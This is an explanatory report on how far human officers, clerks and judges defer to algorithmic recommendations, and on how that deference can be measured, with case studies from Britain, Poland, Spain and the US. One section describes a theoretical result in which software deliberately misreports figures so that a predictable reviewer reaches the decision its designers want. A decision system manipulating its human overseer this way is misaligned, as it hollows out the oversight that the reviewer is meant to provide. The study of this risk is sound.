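An officer may have little reason to defer to software even if it errs less often than she does. If 5 in 100 claims are fraudulent, a program that never flags anyone is right 95 percent of the time but catches no fraud. If the developers trained the software on past refusals and tested it against them, its accuracy measures how well it imitates earlier officers, including their mistakes. Software that is accurate on average can also be inaccurate for a small group, such as claimants who are paid in cash. And the score estimates the chance of fraud, while the officer has to decide whether to refuse the claim. If a claimant forgot to declare £40 from a weekend job and the rules give the officer some discretion, the software's error rate in detecting fraud is no guide to how she should use that discretion.

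The second premise fails whenever the reviewer has useful information that the software lacks. Suppose that in 5 of the 26 disagreements the officer has a document the software never received, such as the hospital letter, and that she is right about 4 of those 5. If she overrides the software in those 5 cases and follows it in the other 95, she corrects four mistakes and adds one. The total number of mistakes falls from 10 to 7, fewer than either would make alone, even though she is less accurate than the software overall.

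She can therefore be justified in overriding the software even if it is more accurate than she is overall. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she needs to be right more than half the time in the kind of case where she overrides it. If wrongly refusing an honest claimant is three times as bad as wrongly paying a dishonest one, she should override a refusal whenever she thinks the claim has more than a one in four chance of being sound.

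People can feel sure they have spotted an exception when they have not. An officer who finds a claimant sincere at interview may think she has information the software lacks, but seeming sincere may be a poor guide to honesty. Her office can test this by following up the cases in which she overrode the software. If only 6 of her last 20 overrides turn out to have been right, she should stop trusting whatever prompted them, at least where wrongly overriding the software is as bad as wrongly following it.

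Even where both premises hold, always following the software has drawbacks that the argument omits. Someone has to keep checking whether the first premise is still true. If the rules on income change in April and every officer signs every output, the software's error rate could double without anyone in the office noticing. Officers who stop judging cases may also lose the ability to judge them, a risk that Lange calls "expertise atrophy". Zerilli and colleagues describe a related "control problem", that people tend to stop monitoring a system that is usually right. These risks are a reason to have some officers independently judge a sample of cases, but they don't show that Ines should override the software more often.

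### Deference without a mistake

Ruth's twelve refusals do not fit the argument from error rates, because she did not think the software was more likely to be right. She may have been responding sensibly to the rules of her office.

Suppose the office expects each officer to finish 30 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every 15 minutes. Approving the draft takes one click, but overriding it requires a written explanation that takes another 30 minutes, the time for two more claims. An officer who overrides four drafts will finish 22 claims instead of 30. If her appraisal depends on the number she finishes, she has a strong reason to approve a draft she doubts.

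Fear of blame can have the same effect, even without time pressure. Say Ruth thinks a claimant is 70 percent likely to be honest. If she grants the claim and he turns out to be a fraud, her manager will ask why she ignored a score of 91. If she refuses and he was honest, she can say she followed the system, and he may never appeal. Granting the claim therefore carries a 30 percent risk of trouble for her, while refusing it carries almost none. Even if she were 95 percent sure he was honest, refusing would still be safer for her.

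Training Ruth about automation bias would not help, because she has not overestimated the software. The office would have to change how an override affects her. It could follow up wrongful refusals as carefully as wrongful payments, and it could stop counting time spent on overrides against the daily target.

Managers have decent reasons to ask officers to explain each override. An override may reflect the officer's prejudices, and the explanations can show developers where the software goes wrong. Asking for a one-sentence reason with every decision, including those that follow the algorithm, would keep that record without penalising only the officers who disagree. At a minute per claim, this would add half an hour to a day of 30 claims. Some officers would doubtless paste the same sentence into every file, but the repetition would make them easier to identify.

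### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends what immigration officials might do next and in which cases. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asked what would stop officials with demanding targets and a backlog from rubber-stamping the tool's recommendations.

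The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because an official must still enter it in the main casework system. The ministry added that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant, and that the tool only suggests which case to work on next, not whether to grant an application or bail.

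Much of this is compatible with Privacy International's account. An office with no target for acceptances can still have a target for cases completed, and that alone makes the time spent writing an explanation a burden. Encouraging staff to reject bad recommendations does not remove the extra work of rejecting them. The separate casework entry is a better answer because accepting a recommendation then also takes some effort, although staff can carry out the recommendation without questioning it.

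Privacy International and the Home Office contradict each other on what the tool, IPIC, is for. Privacy International read the training materials as referring to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, the route by which EU citizens living in Britain could stay after Brexit. The Home Office denied that IPIC makes recommendations on bail conditions or removal directions, and the regulator, the ICO, accepted its explanation after reading the unredacted documents. But the ICO was asked whether the Home Office could keep parts of those documents secret. It decided that the Home Office could, and did not investigate how carefully officials review the tool's recommendations.

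Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the regulator on 18 August 2025, covers IPIC and a second tool, used for migrants under electronic monitoring. It alleges that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so that some decisions may be solely automated. When Privacy International announced the complaint, representatives of people affected reported that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without recording any reasons. But if the system prompts officials for reasons only when they reject a recommendation, even an official who had studied the file closely might record none.

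In May 2026 the group's page on the complaint still gave no outcome. *New report*, published on 27 October 2026 by Open Rights Group, another campaign group, describes "near total secrecy" about AI across the immigration system. The public evidence is therefore limited. It supports the conclusion that IPIC's design makes it harder, in at least one respect, to reject a recommendation than to accept it, but it does not show how often officials accept recommendations they would have rejected on their own judgement.

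### Steering someone who never follows the output

In all these examples the algorithm affects the decision because the reviewer adopts its output. Ruqing Xu and Sarah Dean proved that an algorithm can also control someone who changes every recommendation she receives, if her changes are predictable.

One example is a loan manager who treats high probabilities as lower than they are. The software estimates a 0.8 chance that an applicant will repay. If it reports that figure, the manager decides as though the chance were 0.67. If it reports 0.94, she decides as though the chance were 0.8, which is what the software's designers wanted.

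A probability of 0.8 that the applicant repays means odds of 4 to 1. In the example, the manager acts on the square root of the odds the software reports, so 4 to 1 becomes 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67. To make her act on 4 to 1, the software has to report 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

Xu and Dean use a more general formula, taken from psychological research on how people perceive probabilities. If the software reports a probability *n*, the reviewer acts on a probability *y* such that

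*y* / (1 − *y*) = δ × (*n* / (1 − *n*))^γ

Here γ describes how strongly the loan manager responds to differences in the reported odds, and δ describes how favourable she is to this kind of applicant. She has γ = 0.5 and δ = 1. Someone more lenient towards women than men has a higher δ for women, and the software can compensate for that too. In another example, the designers want a judge to reach a decision of 0.4 for both a woman and a man, so the software has to recommend 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man.

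The result does not depend on this formula. The software can bring about the decision its designers want exactly when some report would lead the reviewer to make it. If a manager never treats an applicant without a guarantor as having more than a 0.75 chance of repaying, no report will get her to treat one as having a 0.8 chance.

In the model, the software can learn how she responds without deceiving anyone, because a record of her decisions from a period when it reported truthfully can be enough. It is enough, for example, if the applicants vary sufficiently and include two who looked identical to her but received different reports. Any difference between her decisions on those two must come from the reports, so it shows how strongly she responds to them.

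Counting overrides can therefore miss deference. The manager departs from the figure on her screen every time, so she seems independent, but the software determines each result. Giving her more to read does not necessarily reduce its control. The reviewer in the model can use other facts about the applicant, but the software still controls her decisions because it has those facts and can predict how she will react to them. She would be harder to steer if she had information that the software lacked, such as what she learned in a phone call with the applicant's employer.

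Xu and Dean deliberately leave out that possibility. They also assume that the software knows the right decision exactly and that the reviewer always responds consistently. The theorem therefore describes the most that steering could achieve under ideal conditions, not evidence that any lender does this. A bank might still have reason to use such software, either to cancel out a manager's bias towards applicants of his own race or to impose its own preferences while he continues to sign the decisions. Xu and Dean describe their approach as a "soft" way to implement the algorithm's decision, one that comes close to replacing the human.

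A reviewer who realises that the software is offsetting her adjustments can make larger ones. Suppose a loan officer wants to be more generous to some applicants than the bank does, so she doubles the odds she receives. For an applicant with true odds of 1 to 1, the software reports 1 to 2, and her doubling brings the odds back to 1 to 1. Once she works out that the report is half the true figure, she multiplies by four and gets the 2 to 1 she wanted. The software then reports a quarter of the true odds, she multiplies by eight, and so on. Eventually the reports for nearly all applicants are so close to zero that she can learn almost nothing from them.

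Xu and Dean show that if the software and the decision-maker instead choose their strategies at the same time, each anticipating the other, the software will share only coarse information. It gives her a range that contains its preferred figure, because she would use an exact figure to get her own way. For example, she might have to decide on a loan knowing only that the applicant's chance of repaying is between 0.6 and 0.9.

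## How deference can be measured

Most offices that want to know whether their officers defer start with the override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the algorithm's output. The software can log it automatically. Researchers more often use its complement, the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, eight of which reported the agreement fraction.

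A low override rate can come from rubber-stamping or from careful officers using good software. If the software is right about 98 claims in 100, an officer who judges every claim perfectly overrides 2 percent of its outputs. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. As with Ines and Colin, that figure could reflect either careful agreement or blind approval.

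A high override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose the software is right about 90 of 100 claims and an officer overrides ten of its outputs at random. On average, she corrects one mistake and introduces nine, so the total rises from 10 to 18. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Colin, who never overrides anything, would fail that comparison, but this officer would pass because her override rate and the software's error rate are both 10 percent. An office that sets a minimum override rate gives its staff a reason to override at random.

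How often people override an algorithm does not show whether their overrides improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. It compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had released the same share. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random, while 10 percent beat the algorithm. The skilled and unskilled judges overrode it at similar rates, so an inspector could not have used those rates to tell them apart. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with a close reading of individual cases, because a high rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

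### Recording a decision before showing the output

The override rate lacks a comparison with what the officer would have decided unaided. To supply one, the office can ask her to decide first, record her answer, show her the output and let her revise. Her first answer is the blind judgement. The office can then calculate a switch rate:

switch rate = cases in which she switches to the output ÷ cases in which her blind judgement and the output differ

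Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the same quantity, expressed as a probability. They leave it undefined where the person's own judgement agrees with the software's output, because following the output and ignoring it then lead to the same decision. If Ines's blind judgement matches the software every time, her switch rate is undefined. Ruth's twelve reluctant refusals would all count as switches.

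Colin has no blind judgement to record, and making him form one changes how he works. Even with other officers, the procedure may make them defer less, because people who have just committed to an answer may hold on to it more firmly. The EDPS notes that delaying the output can reduce automation bias. The procedure is therefore a useful safeguard, but the switch rate in a test may be lower than in ordinary work.

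An officer who switches her decision after seeing the algorithm's score is not always deferring to it. She may see a score of 91, return to the bank statements, find a transfer she had missed and refuse the claim for that reason. People also change their minds on a second reading without seeing a score. The office can estimate how often this happens by returning some claims to officers without a score and counting the reversals.

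For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |output − first estimate|

Suppose an officer estimates that the council has overpaid a claimant by £400. The software's figure is £1,000, and she settles on £850. She has moved £450 of the £600 between the two figures, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept her own figure and 1 if she had adopted the software's. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the software's figure.

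The vertical bars in the formula discard the direction of the change. An officer who reacts to the software by lowering her estimate from £400 to £100 scores 0.5, the same as one who raises it to £700. Without the bars, she scores −0.5, which distinguishes the two cases. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 can describe ten officers who each moved halfway to the software's figure or five who adopted it and five who ignored it.

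### A test with 200 claims

Suppose the office runs this procedure on 200 claims. The officers' blind judgement matches the output in 170 of them, or 85 percent. After they see the output, their decisions match it in 196, or 98 percent. No officer switches away from an output they had already agreed with, so the officers switch to the output in 26 of the 30 claims where they had disagreed with it, a switch rate of 87 percent.

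The 98 percent figure overstates how often the software determined the decision, because the officers would have made 170 of those decisions anyway. The output changed 26 decisions, 13 percent of the total. But when it differed from what an officer would have decided alone, the officer nearly always followed it.

Every decision is either to grant or to refuse, so when an officer and the software differ, exactly one of them is right. Investigators look into the 30 claims and find the following:

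| | Software right, officer wrong at first | Software wrong, officer right at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **Officer switched to the output** | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| **Officer kept her own decision** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Final decision correct** | 17 | 3 | 20 |

Among these 30 claims, the officers alone would have made 12 correct decisions and the software alone 18. Together they made 20, because the officers overrode the software only four times, avoiding three mistakes and causing one. People can therefore defer heavily and still improve on the software's decisions. But the officers also gave up the correct decision in 9 of the 12 cases they would have got right alone.

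A single switch rate does not show this, so researchers calculate separate rates for right and wrong outputs. The officers followed 17 of 18 right outputs (94 percent) and 9 of 12 wrong ones (75 percent). *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the first rate by the second, which gives 1.26 here. Someone who followed outputs regardless of whether they were right would score about 1, so the officers were only slightly more likely to follow right outputs than wrong ones.

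Published figures are hard to compare because researchers use the same names for different calculations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people switch to, which is 9 of 12, or 75 percent. Raees and Papangelis give a formula with the same name that divides the nine by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 30 percent.

Whether a switch rate of 87 percent is too high depends on what the officers could have known. Most researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Guo and colleagues object that this definition does not separate following the software too often from failing to recognise which outputs to follow. They compare each person with a rational decision-maker who has the same evidence and chooses between that person's answer and the software's.

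If such a person could not tell from the files which outputs were wrong, she would follow all 30 and get 18 right. By that standard, the officers' 87 percent would be too low, even though they followed nine wrong outputs. If she could always tell from the files, she would follow only the 18 correct outputs, or 60 percent, and get all 30 cases right.

In that second situation, the officers' 20 correct decisions fall ten short of the ideal. They could have switched in 26 cases and still got 22 right if all four of their overrides had been of wrong outputs. So eight of the ten lost decisions result from switching too often, and two from overriding the wrong cases. Officers who switch too often because they overestimate the software may only need to learn its error rate, while those who fail to spot its mistakes may need better information on the screen or more reason to study it.

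### Planting errors

In the test with 200 claims, somebody had to investigate every disagreement to find out who was right. An inspector who plants the errors already knows. She might swap two claimants' scores and see whether the officer notices:

catch rate = planted errors that the reviewer corrects ÷ all planted errors

The EDPS describes a similar method already used with security staff who screen X-ray images. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed them.

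A low catch rate could come from deference or from lack of skill. To tell which, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also testing reviewers periodically without the machine's help. An officer who decides 18 of 20 test claims correctly with no score on the screen, but only 8 of 20 when the screen shows a wrong score, has the skill but is deferring to the score. An officer who gets 8 right both times needs training in assessing claims.

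The catch rate has an obvious weakness, which is that an officer can reach 100 percent by overriding everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, meaning that the reviewer has to pick out a signal (here, a wrong output) from noise (the sound ones). Signal detection theory therefore counts false alarms as well as catches. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

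where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose two officers each catch 16 of 20 planted errors. One of them overrides 5 percent of sound outputs and has a d′ of about 2.5. The other overrides half of them and has a d′ of about 0.8. The random overrider has the same rate for sound and unsound outputs, so her d′ is zero however often she overrides.

Planting errors in live cases raises an ethical problem because the inspector gives an officer false information about a real person over whom the officer has power. If the officer signs the decision, an honest claimant could lose their rent money. The office can hold back the letters until the test ends, but this delays some payments, and a letter may still be sent by mistake.

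Invented claimants avoid this risk, as fictional threats do in X-ray screening, but an officer may recognise the claimant as fake or waste time trying to phone them. Old claims with altered scores are also safe if nobody reopens the real decisions, but officers will probably realise they are being tested. A fair compromise is to tell staff that tests happen but not when. The office should also avoid punishing individual misses, since fear of punishment may lead officers to override sound outputs to be safe.

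### Withholding the output at random

An office can also measure influence without asking anyone to decide twice. It hides the output in claims chosen at random and lets officers decide as usual. The software still calculates and stores the hidden outputs, so the office can compare them with the decisions:

influence = match rate when officers see the output − match rate when they do not

For the 200 claims, this would be 98 − 85, or 13 percentage points. Dividing that by the 15 percent of claims in which unaided officers differ from the software again gives the switch rate of 87 percent. This shortcut works only if seeing an output never leads an officer to disagree with it when they would have agreed unaided.

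*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of those cases and in about 70 percent of the cases where the judge had not seen it. Showing the judge the recommendation therefore raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points.

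Where officials refuse to randomise, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses one in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Researchers can also use a cutoff. If software recommends refusing claims that score 91 or more, a jump in refusals between 90 and 91 is probably due to the recommendation, because claims with those scores are nearly alike. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates fell sharply at such a cutoff. But if an office's manual tells officers to refuse every claim above 90, the jump is not evidence of deference.

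Officers also change with experience. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out that someone's hundredth encounter with an algorithm may differ greatly from the first, and that only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with this. They separate four effects, which they define for outcomes such as patients' health, but the same comparisons work for match rates.

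Suppose officers who have never seen the software's scores agree with them in 85 percent of claims. When officers first see the scores, they agree in 90 percent, and after six months in 98 percent. The immediate effect is 5 points and the habituation effect is 8, which add up to a global effect of 13. A one-day trial would miss most of the deference. The fourth, the skilling effect, compares officers who have lost access to the software with officers who never had it. If the first group decides 76 percent of claims correctly and the second 80 percent, the effect is −4 points, which would be evidence of the loss of expertise that Lange warns about.

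Hiding the output for randomly chosen claims cannot separate these effects, because officers carry habits from the claims with scores into the claims without them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising officers rather than claims. Some officers always see the output, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered dates. This makes the estimates less precise, which is a serious drawback for an office with only a dozen officers.

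### What ordinary records can show

Some measures need no experiment. Software can log how long each file stays open, and an office can time competent officers to establish the least time a proper review takes. It can then calculate

share of rushed cases = cases decided in less than the minimum time ÷ all cases

If Colin approves a refusal nine seconds after opening a forty-page file, he has not reviewed it. A long time proves much less, as Ruth's refusals show, and people can leave a file open without reading it.

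Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a more ambitious measure, which they call the human's share of causal responsibility. Imagine someone who has to guess an officer's decisions without seeing the files. If the officer grants half of all claims, the guesser is completely uncertain about each one. Now somebody tells her the software's output. If she can then predict every decision, the officer has added nothing of her own, and her share is 0. If the output does not help the guesser at all, the officer's share is 1. In between, the share is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

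share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose that in the test with 200 claims the software recommended refusal half the time and the officers departed from its recommendations equally often in both directions. With 196 matches between decisions and recommendations, knowing the recommendation leaves 0.14 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision, so the officers' share is 14 percent. The same calculation for their blind judgements, with 170 matches, gives 61 percent.

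The second figure is odd, because the officers made those blind judgements by themselves. The formula counts only the part of an officer's decisions that the output cannot predict, so independent agreement with the software lowers the officer's share. If Ines had judged a mixture of grants and refusals and always agreed with the software, her share would be 0, the same as Colin's. The random overrider who departs from 10 percent of outputs would have a share of 47 percent, and an officer who decided by tossing a coin would have 100 percent.

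A large share of responsibility therefore does not prove that a person decided well. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on students who classified rectangles as long or short. Students who were poor at the task but had an accurate aid had a share of 46 percent, compared with 12 percent if they had used the aid in the best way. They would have scored better by following the aid every time.

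The measure is most useful as a warning. A share near zero over thousands of cases means that the output almost completely predicts the decisions, so an inspector should find out why. The measure also requires stable behaviour over the period, because a change of software or staff would mix two patterns.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The switch rate, the weight of advice and random withholding can all be used without knowing the right answer. Calculating separate rates for right and wrong outputs requires knowing it, and many offices can't find it out for one of the two possible decisions. Later checks may reveal fraud in a claim that an officer paid, but the office may never learn that a claim she refused was honest. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

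Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly withholding the score partly solves this problem. Suppose officers without the score pay 70 of 100 claims, and later checks find that 60 of those were honest and 10 fraudulent. Officers with the score pay 74 of another 100, of which 65 were honest and 9 fraudulent. The total number of honest claims in each hundred, *G*, is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because the office divided the claims at random.

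- Without the score, the officers paid 10 fraudulent claims and refused *G* − 60 honest ones, so they made *G* − 50 mistakes.
- With the score, they paid 9 fraudulent claims and refused *G* − 65 honest ones, so they made *G* − 56 mistakes.

The score prevented six mistakes, whatever *G* is. The office still can't tell how many mistakes the officers make in total, or which claimants they wronged. The method also assumes that claimants behave the same way whether or not the officer saw a score.

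For some decisions, no later fact will show whether the algorithm's output was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses recruitment software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is evidence of unfairness, but the reviewer or her supervisor may have discretion to decide whether the selection is unfair. If people disagree about whether the output was wrong, they will also disagree about whether a reviewer who accepted it was unduly influenced. An office can ask several experienced people to judge such cases without seeing the output, but their majority view is only a substitute for a right answer and may reflect the same prejudices.

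### Small samples and watched reviewers

The test covered 200 claims, but its most worrying result, that officers followed 75 percent of the software's wrong outputs, is based on only 12 such outputs. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 43 to 95 percent. The evidence that the officers improved on the software is even weaker, because it consists of three good overrides and one bad one. If they had picked four of the 30 disagreements at random to override, they would have done at least as well about one time in six.

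The office would need about 1,670 claims to collect 100 wrong outputs that officers would have got right alone. At 30 claims a day, one officer would take 56 days to process them, not counting the time needed to investigate disagreements. Pooling results from several officers would be faster, but the average may not describe any of them. If half the officers never defer and half always do, the average switch rate is about 50 percent.

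People also behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. An officer who expects an inspector to read her blind judgements will probably study the files more closely than usual. Laboratory experiments can instead overstate deference. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with their expertise, so they may have had little reason to resist a wrong output.

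Continuous measurement reduces the distortion, because officers eventually stop treating each case as a test. It also creates a detailed record of how each officer responds to outputs. Software would need such a record to steer officers in the way Xu and Dean describe, so the office should keep it away from whoever tunes the scores. If the office can run only an occasional test, it can at least compare the test with its ordinary logs. When officers spend eleven minutes on a claim during the test week and four minutes in the weeks around it, the test has probably understated how much they usually defer.

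## What studies have found about deference

Clerks in Polish job centres overrode their profiling software in about 1 case in 100. The judge in the Dane County trial went against the bail algorithm in about 1 case in 4 after seeing its recommendation. Some such differences between studies reflect real differences between workplaces, while others arise because one study counted final decisions and another compared decisions made with and without the algorithm's output.

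Reviews of the research also seem to disagree. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) found that most studies suggest people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed research on courts and concluded that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Both can be right, because a judge who ignores recommendations at random oversees the algorithm badly without deferring to it.

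### Override records from Poland, Spain and Catalonia

In 2014 the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The software took eight facts from each person's registration. A clerk then interviewed the person and entered answers to 16 more questions. The software proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that clerks changed just under 1 percent of profiles in early statistics. In later figures, the share was below 4 percent.

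The clerks accepted the software's profiles even though, in an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to justify a profile only if it differed from the software's. Like Ruth, many of them may have signed things they doubted.

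The Polish rate can also make clerks look more passive than they were. For one interview question, about the main obstacle to returning to the job market, the clerk had to choose among 22 set answers. A clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile, which offered the most help, could pick the answers that produced it and then accept the result. The software would log no override, even though the clerk had made the decision. Researchers found that some clerks did influence profiles this way.

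Some researchers recommend comparing the override rate with the software's error rate, but that was also impossible here. The labour ministry had tuned the scoring so that about 60 percent of people would fall into the second profile and 20 percent into each of the others. A jobseeker's profile therefore depended partly on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, and nothing learned later about the jobseeker could show that the profile was wrong.

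Deference also varied between offices, which a national average does not show. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. *How context matters* (2025) draws on the Polish case and identifies four kinds of influence on how well frontline welfare staff can oversee such systems: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the limits of human attention and reasoning, which cannot explain why clerks with the same software behaved so differently from one town to the next.

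Police in Spain accept VioGén's risk scores almost as often, in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this rate that an algorithm is in effect making the decision. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes the same figure to officials, so both reports may be using one official count.

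Whether 95 percent is too high depends partly on how good the scores are. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* concludes that the system works, by a standard measure of how well scores separate higher-risk from lower-risk cases. The record of killings looks much worse at first, since a judicial review of 98 homicides found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

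However, most women in the system receive a low rating. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), there are more than 100,000 active cases, and about 85 percent of the women are classed as facing little risk. If the mix was similar when the killings happened, the 15 percent of women with higher ratings accounted for 44 percent of the reviewed homicides. They would have been more than four times as likely to be killed as women with low ratings, even though higher ratings brought regular patrols and access to a shelter. This difference gives officers some reason to follow the score in most cases.

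That does not clear the officers, because about 14 percent of women rated low and 8 percent of those rated negligible later reported being harmed again. Some of these ratings may have been reasonable when the police made them, since a low risk is not zero. In other cases, an officer may have kept the score despite having evidence that it missed. The 95 percent figure does not distinguish between these cases. To find out more, the police could mix the files of women who were harmed again with files of women who were not, remove the scores and ask experienced officers to rate the risk.

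The evidence on deference is weakest for RisCanvi, which the Catalan prison service uses to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Eticas writes that humans mostly "seem to simply accept by default" what the algorithm produces, but gives no rate. The claim is worth testing properly because the tool made many mistakes in the only official performance report, from 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a sensitivity of 77 percent and a specificity of 57 percent, which in standard usage means that the tool rated as risky 77 percent of those who reoffended and 43 percent of those who did not.

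Suppose 20 of 100 inmates would reoffend. The tool would rate about 15 of those 20 as risky, along with about 34 of the 80 who would not reoffend. Staff who accepted every rating would treat about 34 people as more dangerous than they were.

These figures are old, and the tool has since changed. Euronews (2024) reports that since 2016 the tool has distinguished between kinds of reoffending, which the researcher Antonio Andrés Pueyo believes has reduced the number of inmates wrongly rated as risky. The Spanish firm Dribia analysed ministry data from 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases". But a fair tool can still make mistakes, and a prison official who accepts its ratings without reading the file will miss them.

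### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions close to those of the planted-error test, although nobody misled staff on purpose. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records on the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the program labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

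The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the program could miss part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those where the law gave workers no choice.

The tool changed which calls the workers investigated. The share they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county could not afford more, but among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, it rose from 58 to 71 percent.

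Yet the workers did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated 66 percent of the families that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that had the label by mistake. Some of the mislabelled families may have been investigated for other reasons, since a worrying phone call can justify an investigation whatever the score. If these families would otherwise have been investigated at the average rate of 45 percent, the label added about 12 percentage points. It probably added less, because their correct scores were likely to be above average too.

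Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who then visited accepted more than half of the underestimated families for services, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the call workers had generally picked families who needed help. Families that belonged in the mandatory range were as likely to be investigated as those labeled mandatory, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

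Workers were less likely to correct scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they treated these families much like families whose scores were right. This may be because a worker can easily see a past referral that is missing from the score, but has nothing particular to look for when a score is inflated.

The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues is the best field evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but these mistakes were unusually easy to catch because workers could still find the correct information in the county's database. If the database itself had been wrong, or if the model had given too much weight to a family's past use of public services, reading the same records would not have revealed the problem. The study also measured most errors against what the model would have produced with correct inputs, which does not always match the family's actual situation.

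### A judge with and without the recommendation

In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the algorithm's output only in randomly chosen cases. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a written promise or to require cash bail.

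The interim data of Ben-Michael and colleagues cover 1,891 hearings. The 5.6-point rise in the judge's agreement, which has a standard error of 2, came from both kinds of recommendation:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge required cash bail when the algorithm recommended it** | 43% | 52% |
| **Judge released when the algorithm recommended release** | 85% | 89% |
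| **Judge required cash bail, all cases** | 25% | 26% |

As in Allegheny County, the output hardly affected how many people received the harsher decision but had some effect on who did. Anyone who looked only at the total number of bail orders would have concluded that the judge ignored the algorithm.

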